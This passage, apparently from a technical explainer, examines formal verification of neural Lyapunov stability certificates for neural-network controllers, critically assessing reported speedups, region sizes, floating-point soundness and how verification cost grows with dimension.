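That second effect is invisible to the coefficients, and the rule can fail because of it. Consider

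$$F(x) = \tfrac1{10}x_1 + x_2^2 - |x_2| + \tfrac12, \qquad 0 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad -1 \le x_2 \le 1,$$

whose minimum is $\tfrac14$. The tangent at zero bounds $x_2^2$ below by 0, and the chord bounds $-|x_2|$ below by $-1$, which gives $F \ge \tfrac1{10}x_1 - \tfrac12$. The coefficient of $x_2$ is zero, so the rule cuts $x_1$. Each piece has the same bound and again a zero coefficient on $x_2$, so the rule would go on cutting $x_1$ for ever. The longest-side rule cuts $x_2$ at 0. On either half $|x_2|$ is linear, the midpoint tangent to $x_2^2$ gives $F \ge \tfrac1{10}x_1 + \tfrac14$, and the proof is complete.

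Exact zeros like this come from symmetry and are probably rare in a trained network. But if a run stalls, it's worth trying the other rule.

### Adjusting the levels during the run

The levels $c_1$ and $c_2$ are hard to guess. Training removes most violations of the decrease condition, but small ones tend to remain near both ends of the band. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work found the best levels by bisection, repeating the whole verification for each candidate. Narrowing one level from an interval of length 1 to within 0.001 takes ten runs, and unsuccessful runs may last until the time limit.

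Algorithm 3 in the 2025 paper adjusts both levels within a single run:

1. Take a batch of boxes from the stack and bound $V$ and $\dot V$ on each.
2. Discard every box on which the bounds prove that $V$ decreases, or that the box lies entirely outside the band.
3. Among the remaining boxes, take the one with the worst bound and search it for a counterexample. In a small box, the search can find violations that it missed during training.
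4. If it finds one, at a state where $V = v$, compare $v$ with the two levels. If $v$ is closer to $c_1$, raise $c_1$ to $v + \epsilon$. Otherwise lower $c_2$ to $v - \epsilon$. The small margin $\epsilon$ puts the counterexample just outside the band.
5. Split the remaining boxes, return the halves to the stack and repeat until the stack or the band is empty.

The verifier never has to revisit a discarded box, because $c_1$ only rises and $c_2$ only falls. Each discarded box satisfied the condition in one of three ways, and each way remains valid at the final levels. If $\dot V$ was negative throughout the box, that doesn't depend on the levels. If $V$ was above $c_2$ throughout, it is also above any lower $c_2$, and if $V$ was below $c_1$ throughout, it is also below any higher $c_1$.

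On the system $\dot x = -x + x^3$, suppose the run starts with the box $[-1.1, 1.1]$, $c_1 = 0.107$ and $c_2 = 0.320$. States beyond $|x| = 1$ move away from the origin, so there are real violations. If the search finds $x = 1.05$, where $V = 0.306$, then with $\epsilon = 0.001$, $c_2$ drops to 0.305. Further counterexamples lower it below $V(1) = 0.290$, after which none remain.

Narrowing the band weakens the result. Lowering $c_2$ shrinks the set of starting states that the certificate covers, and raising $c_1$ enlarges the central region, where the certificate proves only that trajectories don't leave. In the cubic system this loses nothing, because the states beyond $|x| = 1$ don't converge anyway. A violation in the middle of the band weakens the result much more, because the algorithm has to discard everything on one side of it.

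The outcome can also depend on the order in which the search finds violations. Take a band from 0 to 1 with violations at $V = 0.35$ and $V = 0.6$, and ignore $\epsilon$. If the search finds 0.35 first, $c_1$ rises to 0.35. The second violation is then closer to the lower end, so $c_1$ rises again and the final band runs from 0.6 to 1. If the search finds 0.6 first, $c_2$ falls to 0.6 and then to 0.35, and the final band runs from 0 to 0.35. The certificate for the band from 0 to 0.35 proves convergence to the centre from a modest region, while the one for the band from 0.6 to 1 leaves most of the range of $V$ in the excluded centre. Verified-Intelligence therefore overstates the rule when it says that a user without good initial values can start from 0 and 1 and let the run find the "optimal" levels. The rule should still work well when the only violations are near the ends.

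### What "falsified" means here

Algorithm 3 moves a level after each counterexample, so it returns "falsified" only when $c_1$ has met $c_2$ and the band is empty. Each counterexample removes at most half the band's width plus $\epsilon$, so a band of width 0.98 with $\epsilon = 0.001$ takes at least nine counterexamples to disappear.

Even then, the system may be stable. The result rules out this $V$ at the levels the run tried, but another $V$ might work for the same controller. For example, Li and colleagues trained controllers for a cart balancing a pole and for the planar quadrotor without the second training stage, which removes counterexamples. All of these controllers passed the test with simulated trajectories, but none passed the PGD test of the Lyapunov condition.

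### A checklist for a claimed certificate

Before relying on a published certificate, a reader should check the following.

- **The region covered.** The certificate applies to the part of $\{V \le c_2\}$ inside the box, so the claim needs the final $c_2$ and the box as well as the network. Boxes can differ between runs. The repository's commands for the Van der Pol oscillator use half-widths of 6 and 9.6, while the paper's example for that system ends at 6 and 8.5. The kind of check matters too. A table in the paper lists "verifiable" levels for three systems with six state variables, but on those systems only PGD confirmed the decrease over the full band.

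- **The excluded centre.** Li and colleagues report that $\{V \le c_1\}$ takes up less than 0.1 percent of the region of attraction on every system in that table. A share of volume makes the centre look smaller as the dimension rises. If it has the same shape as the full region, 0.1 percent of the volume means 3 percent of the width in two dimensions, but 32 percent in six. For the six-variable systems the table gives 0 percent, which means that none of 50 million random points landed in the centre. A tolerance in the inequality can also hide a centre. A simplified discrete-time example in the tutorial requires $V(f(x)) - V(x) + 0.1\,V(x) < 10^{-6}$, which lets $V$ rise where it is already tiny. For trajectories that stay in the box, this proves only that $V$ eventually falls to about $10^{-5}$.

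- **The face condition.** Algorithm 3 checks only the decrease in the band, so a "verified" result from it doesn't show that trajectories stay in the box. That takes the separate runs on the faces. If those runs prove $V > c_2$ on every face, the sublevel set doesn't touch the boundary and the direction of the flow there is irrelevant. Li and colleagues train for this by pushing $V$ towards 1 at the edge of the box. A face check for the initial $c_2$ remains valid if the level falls later.

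- **Unsupported operators.** The tutorial's list of supported operations includes division, powers, exponentials, logarithms and the common trigonometric functions. A user can often build a missing function from these, as with $\sinh(x) = \tfrac12(e^x - e^{-x})$. Replacing it with an approximation is different, because the proof then concerns the approximation unless someone also bounds the error. Operations inside $V$ need a relaxation for their derivative as well as for their value.

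- **Time-outs.** The solver's standard limit is 360 seconds, far too short for hard systems (the cart and pole took Li and colleagues about 21 hours). More time doesn't guarantee an answer. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software has an interface to the verifier, points out that beta-CROWN is complete only for networks whose nonlinearities are all piecewise linear, such as ReLU. Lyapunov conditions with tanh, sines and products fall outside that class. An unfinished run may still be useful. If $V$ is above 0.7 on every unresolved box, for example, lowering $c_2$ to 0.7 gives a complete proof for the smaller band.

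Rounding and the accuracy of the model also belong on the list, and both need more explanation.

### Floating-point rounding

The verifier computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding may make a lower bound slightly too high. The usual remedy is to round outward, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) counts CROWN among the methods that bound the real-number function correctly despite rounding. However, the algorithm printed in Li and colleagues' tutorial has no step that rounds outward.

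The controller also runs in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations matters. Evaluated from left to right in single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, but $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. Different hardware adds numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce different outputs on two machines. Szász and colleagues used this to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it.

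Murray (2026) studied how much this matters for ordinary networks, using image classifiers, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He used a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself. On three normally trained models, he found no false certificate for any test image at the standard size of input change. He then added a bias of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. But single-precision numbers near a million are $\tfrac1{16}$ apart, so the cancellation leaves large errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those it approved.

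He also developed a certifier that accounts for both kinds of rounding, but it works only with activations that floating-point arithmetic computes exactly. This excludes tanh and sigmoid, and therefore the controllers of Li and colleagues.

Control tolerates rounding better in one respect, because $V$ is used only in the proof and never runs on the controller's hardware. Rounding in the controller changes $u$ slightly, which acts like a small disturbance, and a margin in the decrease condition can absorb it. Verifying $\dot V < -\eta$ for some small positive $\eta$ is therefore safer than verifying $\dot V < 0$. Rounding is a greater concern for thin bands. Near $V = 0.2$, single-precision numbers are about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so a band of width $10^{-5}$, like the one for the planar quadrotor, contains only about 670 of them.

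### The model and the real system

The verifier takes the equations of motion as given. If the real system follows $\dot x = f(x) + \delta$, with an unknown error $\delta$, then

$$\dot V = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) + \nabla V(x)\cdot\delta,$$

and $V$ still decreases wherever the second term is smaller than the proved margin. In the one-variable example, $f$ is at most $-0.171$ on the box, so any error below 0.171 is harmless there. Closer to the equilibrium the margin shrinks, and even a small constant error moves the point at which the system settles. The error also has to include delay, since a digital controller updates its output at intervals while the continuous-time proof assumes that it reacts instantly.

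The verifier can handle a bounded disturbance directly if the graph takes it as a further input $w$ with its own interval. The tutorial gives a condition of this kind for discrete time:

$$V(f(x,w)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) + \psi(w), \qquad \psi(w) \le v,$$

where $\psi$ measures the size of the disturbance and $v$ is its limit. From a state with $V(x) \le \rho$, the next value of $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)\rho + v$, which is no more than $\rho$ as long as $v \le \kappa\rho$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the disturbance may add up to 0.05 per step. The theorem also requires the next state to remain in the box. It then guarantees that the system never leaves the sublevel set, but not that it converges while the disturbance lasts.

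The same method works in continuous time if the decrease and face conditions hold for every $w$ in its interval. It can also cover an uncertain constant such as a drone's mass. If the assumed mass is wrong, the hovering thrust no longer balances the weight, so the excluded centre has to be large enough to contain the shifted equilibrium. Each uncertain quantity adds a dimension to the box the verifier has to split. The certificates of Yang and colleagues assume an exact model, and Mobility Engineering Tech's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* lists disturbances such as a strong gust of wind among the team's plans for future work.

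## Which control systems have been verified, and how fast

In 2025, Li and colleagues proved that a neural Lyapunov function decreases in continuous time for systems with up to four state variables. Verifying each two-variable system took about four seconds. The four-variable system, a cart balancing a pole, took 21 hours. For one six-variable system, they proved only a weaker property, which took 58 hours.

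### Nine systems and three grades of checking

The experiments covered nine systems. Two of them, the pendulum and path tracking (a vehicle following a curved path), each had an easier and a harder version with different limits on the control input. The pendulum's torque limit was 1.02 times the torque needed to hold it horizontal in the harder version and 8.15 times in the easier one.

Li and colleagues trained five controllers for each setting, each from a different random seed, and tested them with simulated trajectories, then PGD, then the verifier. The later checks are stronger but become impractical sooner as the number of variables grows.

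| State variables | Systems | Strongest check passed for the full region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Van der Pol oscillator, double integrator, pendulum, path tracking | Formal proof |
| 4 | Cart and pole | Formal proof |
| 6 | Planar quadrotor, vertical take-off aircraft, ducted fan | PGD search |
| 12 | Quadrotor in three dimensions | Simulated trajectories |

All five controllers passed the check listed for their system, so the paper reports a 100 percent success rate in every row. However, only the checks in the first two rows are proofs.

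### How the networks were trained

These results depend on the training as much as on the verifier. The first stage trains $V$ to approximate a function described by Vladimir Zubov, which is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. A sublevel set with $c_2 = 0.99$ can therefore cover almost the whole region. Each round of training uses one batch of states from inside the current estimate of the region and one from outside it. The second stage removes the remaining counterexamples.

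The balanced sampling matters because the region fills so little of the box, less than 1 percent for the cart and pole, that nearly all randomly drawn states would fall outside it. Li and colleagues tried random sampling on the cart and pole and on the planar quadrotor, and none of the resulting controllers passed even the trajectory test. Training without the first stage also failed every time. The verification times below therefore apply to networks that were already trained to satisfy the condition, and are weak evidence of how the verifier would perform on an arbitrary controller.

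### Verification times against dReal

Li and colleagues ran a comparison with dReal, the usual solver for continuous-time conditions of this kind. The ratios in the table are calculated from their times. The last column gives the share of the region's volume in the excluded centre $\{V \le c_1\}$, where the proof doesn't show that $V$ decreases.

| System | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN | Ratio | Excluded centre |
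|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 39,265 s | 3.94 s | 9,966 | 0.025% |
| Double integrator | 359 s | 3.00 s | 120 | 0.014% |
| Pendulum, large torque | 1,480 s | 3.64 s | 406 | 0.012% |
| Pendulum, small torque | 1,709 s | 3.94 s | 434 | 0.016% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 114 s | 3.77 s | 30 | 0.03% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 142 s | 3.67 s | 39 | 0.08% |
| Cart and pole | no result | 76,443 s | – | 0.003% |

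The reported speedup is 40 to 10,000 times, but both path-tracking speedups are slightly below 40. The 10,000 figure comes from the Van der Pol oscillator alone. On the other five problems, the speedup is between 30 and 434.

The dynamics don't obviously explain dReal's times. Its shortest time was on path tracking, whose equations contain a sine, a cosine and a division. It took 345 times as long on the Van der Pol oscillator, even though that system involves only additions and multiplications.

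alpha-beta-CROWN's times on the two-variable systems are all between 3 and 4 seconds, which suggests that a fixed cost such as starting the program accounts for much of them. In the 2026 verification contest, Ladner and colleagues measured a start-up overhead of 5.6 seconds for alpha-beta-CROWN on their own machines. If the times in the table include a similar overhead, the proofs themselves took even less time than it suggests.

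The cart and pole, which has four variables, took about 19,400 times as long to verify as the slowest two-variable system. Training took 2.1 hours, a tenth of the verification time, whereas the Van der Pol networks took 23 minutes to train and 4 seconds to verify. Li and colleagues attribute much of the increase in verification time to looser bounds on the products in $\dot V$.

Later versions of the verifier may be faster. In Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest, the alpha-beta-CROWN team says that a new technique, Clip-and-Verify, more than halves the running time on neural Lyapunov functions. If the time for the cart and pole were halved, the run would still take more than ten hours.

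The cart and pole has the smallest excluded centre by volume, but not by width. If the centre has the same shape as the full region, it is 7.4 percent as wide as that region, compared with at most 2.8 percent for the two-variable systems.

### How far to trust the speed comparison

Li and colleagues, who develop alpha-beta-CROWN, don't report in their paper what hardware either solver used. In their 2026 tutorial, they say that solvers like dReal make little use of GPUs, which alpha-beta-CROWN relies on. Some of the speedup therefore probably comes from the hardware. A GPU could plausibly explain much of a 30-fold speedup, but it is a less convincing explanation for a 400-fold speedup, let alone a 10,000-fold one.

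The times are also single examples, while the region sizes in the same paper are averages over five seeds. dReal's times vary so much between similar problems that another set of trained networks might give quite different speedups. For the cart and pole, the paper reports that dReal failed to return a status but not how long it ran, so we can't calculate a minimum speedup.

The two solvers also give different guarantees when they don't find a proof. dReal uses a tolerance chosen by the user. If it reports that no violation exists, this proves the exact condition, as does a "verified" result from alpha-beta-CROWN. If it reports a possible violation, the exact condition may still hold and fail only when loosened by the tolerance, whereas a violation reported by alpha-beta-CROWN is always an actual counterexample. This difference matters less here than it would for false conditions, because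 the times in the table are for successful proofs.

The two solvers may also have had different tasks. alpha-beta-CROWN can adjust the levels $c_1$ and $c_2$ during a run, but dReal needs them fixed. The paper doesn't report which levels dReal used, or whether dReal's time includes trying several.

Even with these reservations, the two-variable results are strong evidence that alpha-beta-CROWN is much faster than dReal on small systems, though the size of the speedup is uncertain. The comparison includes no successful dReal runs with more than two variables.

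### Six variables: one proof and three searches

For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues set $c_1 = 0.2$ and $c_2 = 0.2 + 10^{-5}$. The verifier took 209,504 seconds (2.4 days) to prove that $V$ decreases on the thin band between these levels of $V$. This supports forward invariance of $\{V \le 0.2\}$ but not convergence. The run took 2.7 times as long as the cart-pole run and gave a weaker result.

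The region of attraction they report for this quadrotor is a different, larger set that extends to $V = 0.89$. The evidence that $V$ decreases there, outside the centre $\{V \le 0.096\}$, is a PGD search that found no violation. The excluded level, $c_1 = 0.096$, is unusually high compared with all the other systems, where $c_1$ is between 0.003 and 0.022.

Neither the vertical take-off aircraft nor the ducted fan has been formally verified. PGD found no violations between $V = 0.003$ and $0.90$ for the aircraft, or between $0.0058$ and $0.89$ for the ducted fan. This isn't a proof, but it is encouraging because the same search rejected every cart-and-pole and planar-quadrotor controller that had skipped the second training stage.

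### Twelve variables: simulated trajectories

For the three-dimensional quadrotor, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories from inside the sublevel set of the candidate Lyapunov function $V$, and all converged. However, longer PGD searches with more restarts often found states where $V$ increased, even after extended retraining. A $V$ with such a violation isn't a valid Lyapunov function on the region, although the controller may still stabilize the system there.

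A million trajectories can leave much of a twelve-dimensional region untested. If the controller fails in a pocket with the same shape as the region and a third of its width in every direction, that pocket fills only $1/3^{12}$ of the volume, or about two parts in a million. A million uniformly distributed starting states would all miss it about 15 percent of the time.

### The size of the regions

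The paper's other main claim is that its regions of attraction are far larger than those of earlier methods. The comparison uses three methods for discrete-time systems: Yang and colleagues (2024), Zhouxing Shi, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Huan Zhang (2024), and DITL, by Junlin Wu and others (2023). The table compares the average volume of the paper's regions (area, for two variables) with the best result from the three.

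| System | Li and colleagues | Best earlier method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 57.6 | 20.2 | 2.9 |
| Double integrator | 302.5 | 130.3 | 2.3 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2,946.5 | 487.5 | 6.0 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 1,169.2 | 306.3 | 3.8 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 122.0 | 24.1 | 5.1 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 73.8 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Cart and pole | 306.1 | 0.93 | 330 |
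| Vertical take-off aircraft (PGD only) | 19,100 | 49.9 | 383 |
| Planar quadrotor (PGD only) | 6,640,000 | 44.5 | 149,000 |

The abstract gives the improvement as 5 to 150,000 times, but three of the ratios are below 5. But the new method was more reliable. On the small-torque pendulum, it succeeded with all five seeds, while the best earlier method succeeded with two. On the cart and pole, the best earlier figure comes from one successful run out of five.

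The factor of 149,000 for the planar quadrotor is a ratio of volumes in six dimensions, and corresponds to a region about 7.3 times as wide in each direction. Much of the increase comes from the larger training box. The earlier methods trained on a fixed box with a volume of about 2,700, and their regions couldn't extend beyond it. Li and colleagues let the box grow during training, to a volume of about 4.2 billion. Their region has about 2,400 times the volume of the entire earlier box. However, it has passed only a PGD search, while the earlier methods aim for a formal proof.

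For the pendulum, the reported area includes some physical states more than once. In the large-torque example, the box covers angles from $-30$ to 30 radians, more than nine full turns, and speeds from $-120$ to 120 radians per second. One full turn at every speed in that range has an area of 1,508, about half the reported area. The region must therefore contain points that differ only by full turns and so represent the same physical state.

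The double integrator has no finite maximum area to compare with, because a limited force can bring a mass on a line to rest at the target from any starting state, given enough time. The area of 302.5 therefore depends largely on how far the box grew.

The earlier certificates also apply to discrete-time systems, while the new ones apply to continuous-time systems. The comparison is still reasonable as a rough measure of what each training method achieves.

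### Lyapunov problems in the verification contest

The annual contest's organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, so the timings are independent of the tool's developers. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the contest's Lyapunov benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, which also involves a planar quadrotor with six state variables. In each of its 80 problems, the tool must check whether the Lyapunov condition holds on a randomly chosen ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$.

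Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 80 benchmark problems, proving 68 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 12. Vibecheck achieved the same result. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any properties. The time limits for the whole benchmark add up to 0.6 hours, an average of about 27 seconds per problem.

The benchmark takes half a minute, compared with 2.4 days for the thin band, because it is a much easier problem. It replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network that approximates them, so ReLU is the only nonlinear operation in the graph. Such a graph can't multiply the gradient of $V$ by the dynamics, as the continuous-time condition requires. The benchmark uses the training method of Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, which Li and colleagues describe as a discrete-time method. A proof for the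 approximating network also doesn't automatically carry over to the original equations.

A second benchmark, cersyve, concerns safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. A verifier has to check, for every state in a box, that the certificate respects the safety constraints and that the set it describes is forward invariant. These networks also use only ReLU and include the dynamics and the controller. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The time limit averages about 90 seconds per problem.

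Neither benchmark contains a product of a gradient and the dynamics, so alpha-beta-CROWN's perfect scores on them don't measure its speed on continuous-time problems.

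## Why verification fails in higher dimensions, and what tightens it

Verification took about 4 seconds for systems with two state variables and 21 hours for one with four. Adding variables loosens each bound and increases the number of boxes needed to cover the region. A simple model separates the two effects.

### A model of the growth

Suppose that the only error comes from the $n$ products in $\dot V = \nabla V \cdot f$, and that on a box of width $w$ each factor changes by at most $w$. An equal mixture of McCormick planes is then off by at most $w^2/2$ per product, so the total error is at most $nw^2/2$. To prove a decrease that holds with a margin of 0.02, this error must not exceed the margin:

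$$\frac{n w^2}{2} \le 0.02, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \le \frac{0.2}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the region has sides of length 2, a uniform grid needs $10\sqrt n$ intervals per side (ignoring rounding), which makes

$$(10\sqrt n)^n = (100\,n)^{n/2}$$

boxes in total. With the error fixed at that of a single product, $10^n$ boxes would be enough. The remaining factor, $n^{n/2}$, comes from the looser bounds.

| State variables | Boxes with the error of one product | Factor from looser bounds | Boxes needed |
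|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 6 | $10^6$ | 216 | $2 \times 10^8$ |
| 12 | $10^{12}$ | $3 \times 10^6$ | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |

These numbers are only illustrative, but a real run shows roughly how much time they imply. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports a planar quadrotor proof that took 209,504 seconds and 2.63 billion boxes. The time matches the thin-band proof by Li and colleagues to the second, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same run. The verifier handled about 12,600 boxes per second. At that speed, the model's six-variable problem would take 4.8 hours and its twelve-variable problem 7.5 million years.

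In this model, dividing the bounds' error by $k$ allows boxes that are $\sqrt k$ times as wide, which divides the number of boxes by $k^{n/2}$. Halving the error divides the number of boxes by 2 with two variables, 8 with six and 64 with twelve. Doubling the margin has the same effect. But the error would have to be 49 times smaller for the twelve-variable problem to need only as many boxes as the six-variable one.

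Adaptive splitting does better than a uniform grid because it makes small boxes only where the bound fails. A uniform grid has to make every box as small as the hardest spot requires, and in six dimensions even 2.63 billion boxes would give only about 37 intervals per side. For the cart and pole, the region of attraction fills less than 1 percent of the training box. Over most of the rest, the verifier only has to show that $V$ is above $c_2$, which involves no gradient.

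### Costs beyond the model

The model includes one product per state variable but omits the products inside the network. In the earlier example with one hidden layer and a sigmoid output, those products raised the total from 6 to 38. If all 38 contributed equally, the number of boxes would rise by a factor of $(38/6)^3$, or about 250. That is probably too high, since many of these products have small weights.

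Each box also takes more computation, because each intermediate bound on the Jacobian may need its own backward pass. Reusing bounds from a larger box is valid and saves time, but the relaxations remain as loose as on that box.

The margin also varies with position. In the double integrator example, $\dot V = -x_1^2 - x_2^2$, so the margin at distance $r$ from the equilibrium is $r^2$. Since the error grows with $w^2$, the boxes have to shrink in proportion to $r$, and the ring between $r$ and $2r$ needs about the same number of boxes for every $r$. With adaptive splitting, halving the width of the excluded centre adds just one ring, whereas a uniform grid would need $2^n$ times as many boxes. A small excluded centre is therefore practical as long as $V$ decreases around it.

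There is a similar problem at the outer edge if $V$ is the sigmoid of a network $N$. Its gradient contains the factor $V(1-V)$, which is 0.25 at $V = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $V = 0.99$. The function that Li and colleagues train $V$ to imitate has the same property by design. It satisfies

$$\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x) = -a\,(1+W(x))(1-W(x))\,\lVert x\rVert^p,$$

where $a$ and $p$ are positive constants, so its rate of decrease fades to zero as $W$ approaches 1. The error doesn't fade with it unless the box is small. If $N$ ranges from 2 to 5 over a box, the sigmoid's slope ranges from 0.105 to 0.007, and a line that covers the steep end is a poor fit at the flat end. Dividing the condition by $V(1-V)$, as described earlier, removes this factor.

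### Input dimension and network size

A larger network increases the computation needed for each box, but only polynomially. Zhang and colleagues estimate that doubling the width of every layer makes a bound take up to 8 times as much computation. In the model above, adding a sixth state variable multiplies the number of boxes by 39, and adding a twelfth multiplies it by 56. A larger network may also curve more sharply and therefore need smaller boxes.

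Verification can succeed on image classifiers, which have far more inputs, because each pixel may change only slightly. For example, Zhou and colleagues verified a vision transformer with 3,072 inputs and about 76,000 parameters in 11 seconds per image on average, counting only the images for which they succeeded. The input box is so small that one bound over all of it is nearly good enough, and the verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting on neurons. In a stability proof, the boxes become small only when the verifier splits the input region.

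### Telling a loose bound from a false condition

When a run stalls, the user needs to know whether more time would help. If $F$ is positive at a state, every sufficiently small box around that state has a positive computed lower bound, because the relaxation error vanishes as the box shrinks. A region that remains unresolved however finely it is split therefore contains either a violation or a state where $F$ is zero.

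The way the bounds change gives a clue long before that. The error is roughly quadratic in the width, so halving every side of a box quarters it. If the bound is $b_1$ on a box and $b_2$ on the half-size box that contains the same worst point, the true minimum is roughly

$$m \approx \frac{4b_2 - b_1}{3}.$$

A clearly positive $m$ suggests the bound is loose and more splitting will finish the proof. If $m$ is clearly negative, the next step is a thorough search for a counterexample at that spot. A value near zero means the condition has little or no margin there, so changing $c_1$ or $c_2$ is likely to help more than further splitting.

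The earlier function $g'(x) = \tanh'(x) - \tanh'(2x)$ is an example of the last case. With midpoint tangents, its lower bound was $-0.075$ on $[0, 0.3]$ and $-0.022$ on $[0, 0.15]$, which gives the estimate $m \approx -0.004$. On $[0, 0.075]$ the bound is $-0.0056$, and the new estimate is within 0.001 of the true minimum of 0. The estimate is only a guide, since it relies on the boxes already being small enough for the quadratic rule to hold.

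A counterexample shows that the property is false, unless the violation is so small that rounding could have caused it. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers of the 2026 verification contest recomputed the network's output at each reported counterexample. If the output violated the property only when they allowed an error of $10^{-4}$, the tool still received its points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Re-evaluating a suspected counterexample in double precision is a sensible first check for a Lyapunov condition too.

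### Optimised relaxations

The improvement that takes the least programming is to let alpha-CROWN tune the free parameters of the relaxations, such as tangent points and McCormick weights, for each box. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared plain CROWN with alpha-beta-CROWN without branching, which optimises its relaxations, on eight image classifiers with tanh or sigmoid activations. Out of 100 images per network, the optimised version verified between 9 and 48 more. The largest gain was on a tanh network with six layers of 200 neurons, where the count rose from 24 to 72.

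Whether tuning reduces the total computation in branch and bound depends on the dimension, because tuning repeats the backward pass many times. Suppose it takes 20 passes and halves the error. Under the scaling model, the number of boxes then falls by a factor of 8 with six variables, which doesn't offset the extra passes, but by a factor of 64 with twelve, which does. Better fixed lines add no computation per box, so the relaxations that Li and colleagues derived for $\tanh'$ and $\mathrm{sigmoid}'$ are attractive in any dimension. They are also the only improvement of this kind made specifically for derivatives, whereas the gains above concern the outputs of classifiers.

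### Splitting on nonlinear operations

The verifier can split the range of an intermediate quantity instead of the input box. beta-CROWN does this for the inputs of ReLUs, always splitting at zero. GenBaB, from Shi and colleagues' paper on general nonlinearities, extends this to the inputs of any nonlinear operation, including the factors of a product.

Without ReLU's kink at zero, it is harder to choose which quantity to cut and where to cut it. GenBaB computes good cutting points in advance for many possible ranges, by minimising the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the cut, and stores them in a table. To choose the quantity, it estimates the new bound for each candidate without a full backward pass. It recomputes only the relaxations that the cut would change, then uses linear bounds saved from the initial pass to bound the result directly in terms of the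 input.

The gains are largest for strongly curved functions. On four-layer networks with 100 neurons per layer, the number of verified images out of 100 difficult ones rose from 4 to 60 with sine activations and from 25 to 49 with tanh. In an ablation on the sine network, the choice of neuron mattered most. A simpler branching method that always cut in the middle verified 9 images, the new selection rule raised this to 56, and the stored cutting points raised it to 60.

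The results are less impressive for products. In two LSTMs, which multiply sigmoid and tanh outputs, the number of verified images rose from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14. Four vision transformers improved greatly, one of them from 1 to 49 images, but splitting only the ReLUs in that model had already verified 47. On all four, splitting the other operations as well added only one or two images.

The scaling model suggests why splitting factors may not be enough to verify a system with many state variables. Splitting one factor in half halves the error of its product but doesn't change the error of the others. To halve the error of all $n$ products, the verifier may need every combination of these splits, which is $2^n$ branches. Narrowing the input boxes by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ in every direction gives the same reduction with $2^{n/2}$ branches. Splitting factors is better only when a few products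 cause most of the error. This could happen in a Lyapunov condition, for instance if one component of the gradient is much larger than the rest, but the test models were classifiers and a power-grid problem, none of which contains a derivative.

### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that fails to prove the condition on a whole box may still prove it on part of the box. Clip-and-Verify uses this information to shrink the box, whereas ordinary branch and bound discards it and splits the box.

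On a box where $F(x) \ge a^\top x + c$, any state that still needs a proof must satisfy $a^\top x + c \le 0$. What Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping replaces the box with the smallest box that contains all of these states. For a variable with $a_i > 0$, the new upper limit is

$$u_i' = \min\left\{u_i,\; \frac{-c - \sum_{j\ne i}\min(a_j\ell_j,\, a_ju_j)}{a_i}\right\},$$

and a negative $a_i$ raises the lower limit in the same way. This takes only a few operations per variable.

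The double integrator shows how much it can save. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ both run from 0.2 to 0.6, and use the fourth McCormick inequality for both products. The result is

$$\dot V \le 0.8x_1 - 0.24,$$

which reaches 0.24 at $x_1 = 0.6$, so the proof fails. But the bound is negative for $x_1 < 0.3$, so the verifier can cut that part off. On the smaller box the factors have narrower ranges, and the bound improves to $0.6x_1 - 0.31$. This is negative up to $x_1 = 0.517$. After a second cut, the upper bound on what is left is about $-0.29$, and the proof is complete after three bounds and no splits. In the actual algorithm, the verifier splits first and then clips each half with the line it inherited from the parent box.

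A condition joined by "or" gives clipping more to work with. In the two-level criterion, a state remains open only if the bounds fail to prove any of the three alternatives there. The verifier can therefore clip the same box with all three lines. (Zhou and colleagues describe this for conditions joined by "and". Taken literally, that would be unsound, because a state at which only one of the conditions is unproved would be cut off.)

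Complete clipping uses the linear constraints to tighten the intermediate bounds directly. For each selected neuron, it minimises a linear function over the part of the box that satisfies the constraints. With one constraint, this is a fractional knapsack problem, which sorting solves exactly. With several, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a commercial linear programming solver stopped after ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and was similarly accurate.

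The measured gains depend on how hard the problem is:

| Problem | Clipping | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc, 40 Lyapunov problems | none | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| | relaxed, splitting first | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| Planar quadrotor | none | – | over 3 days |
| | relaxed | 2.63 billion | 2.4 days |
| | complete | 1.11 billion | 21.9 hours |

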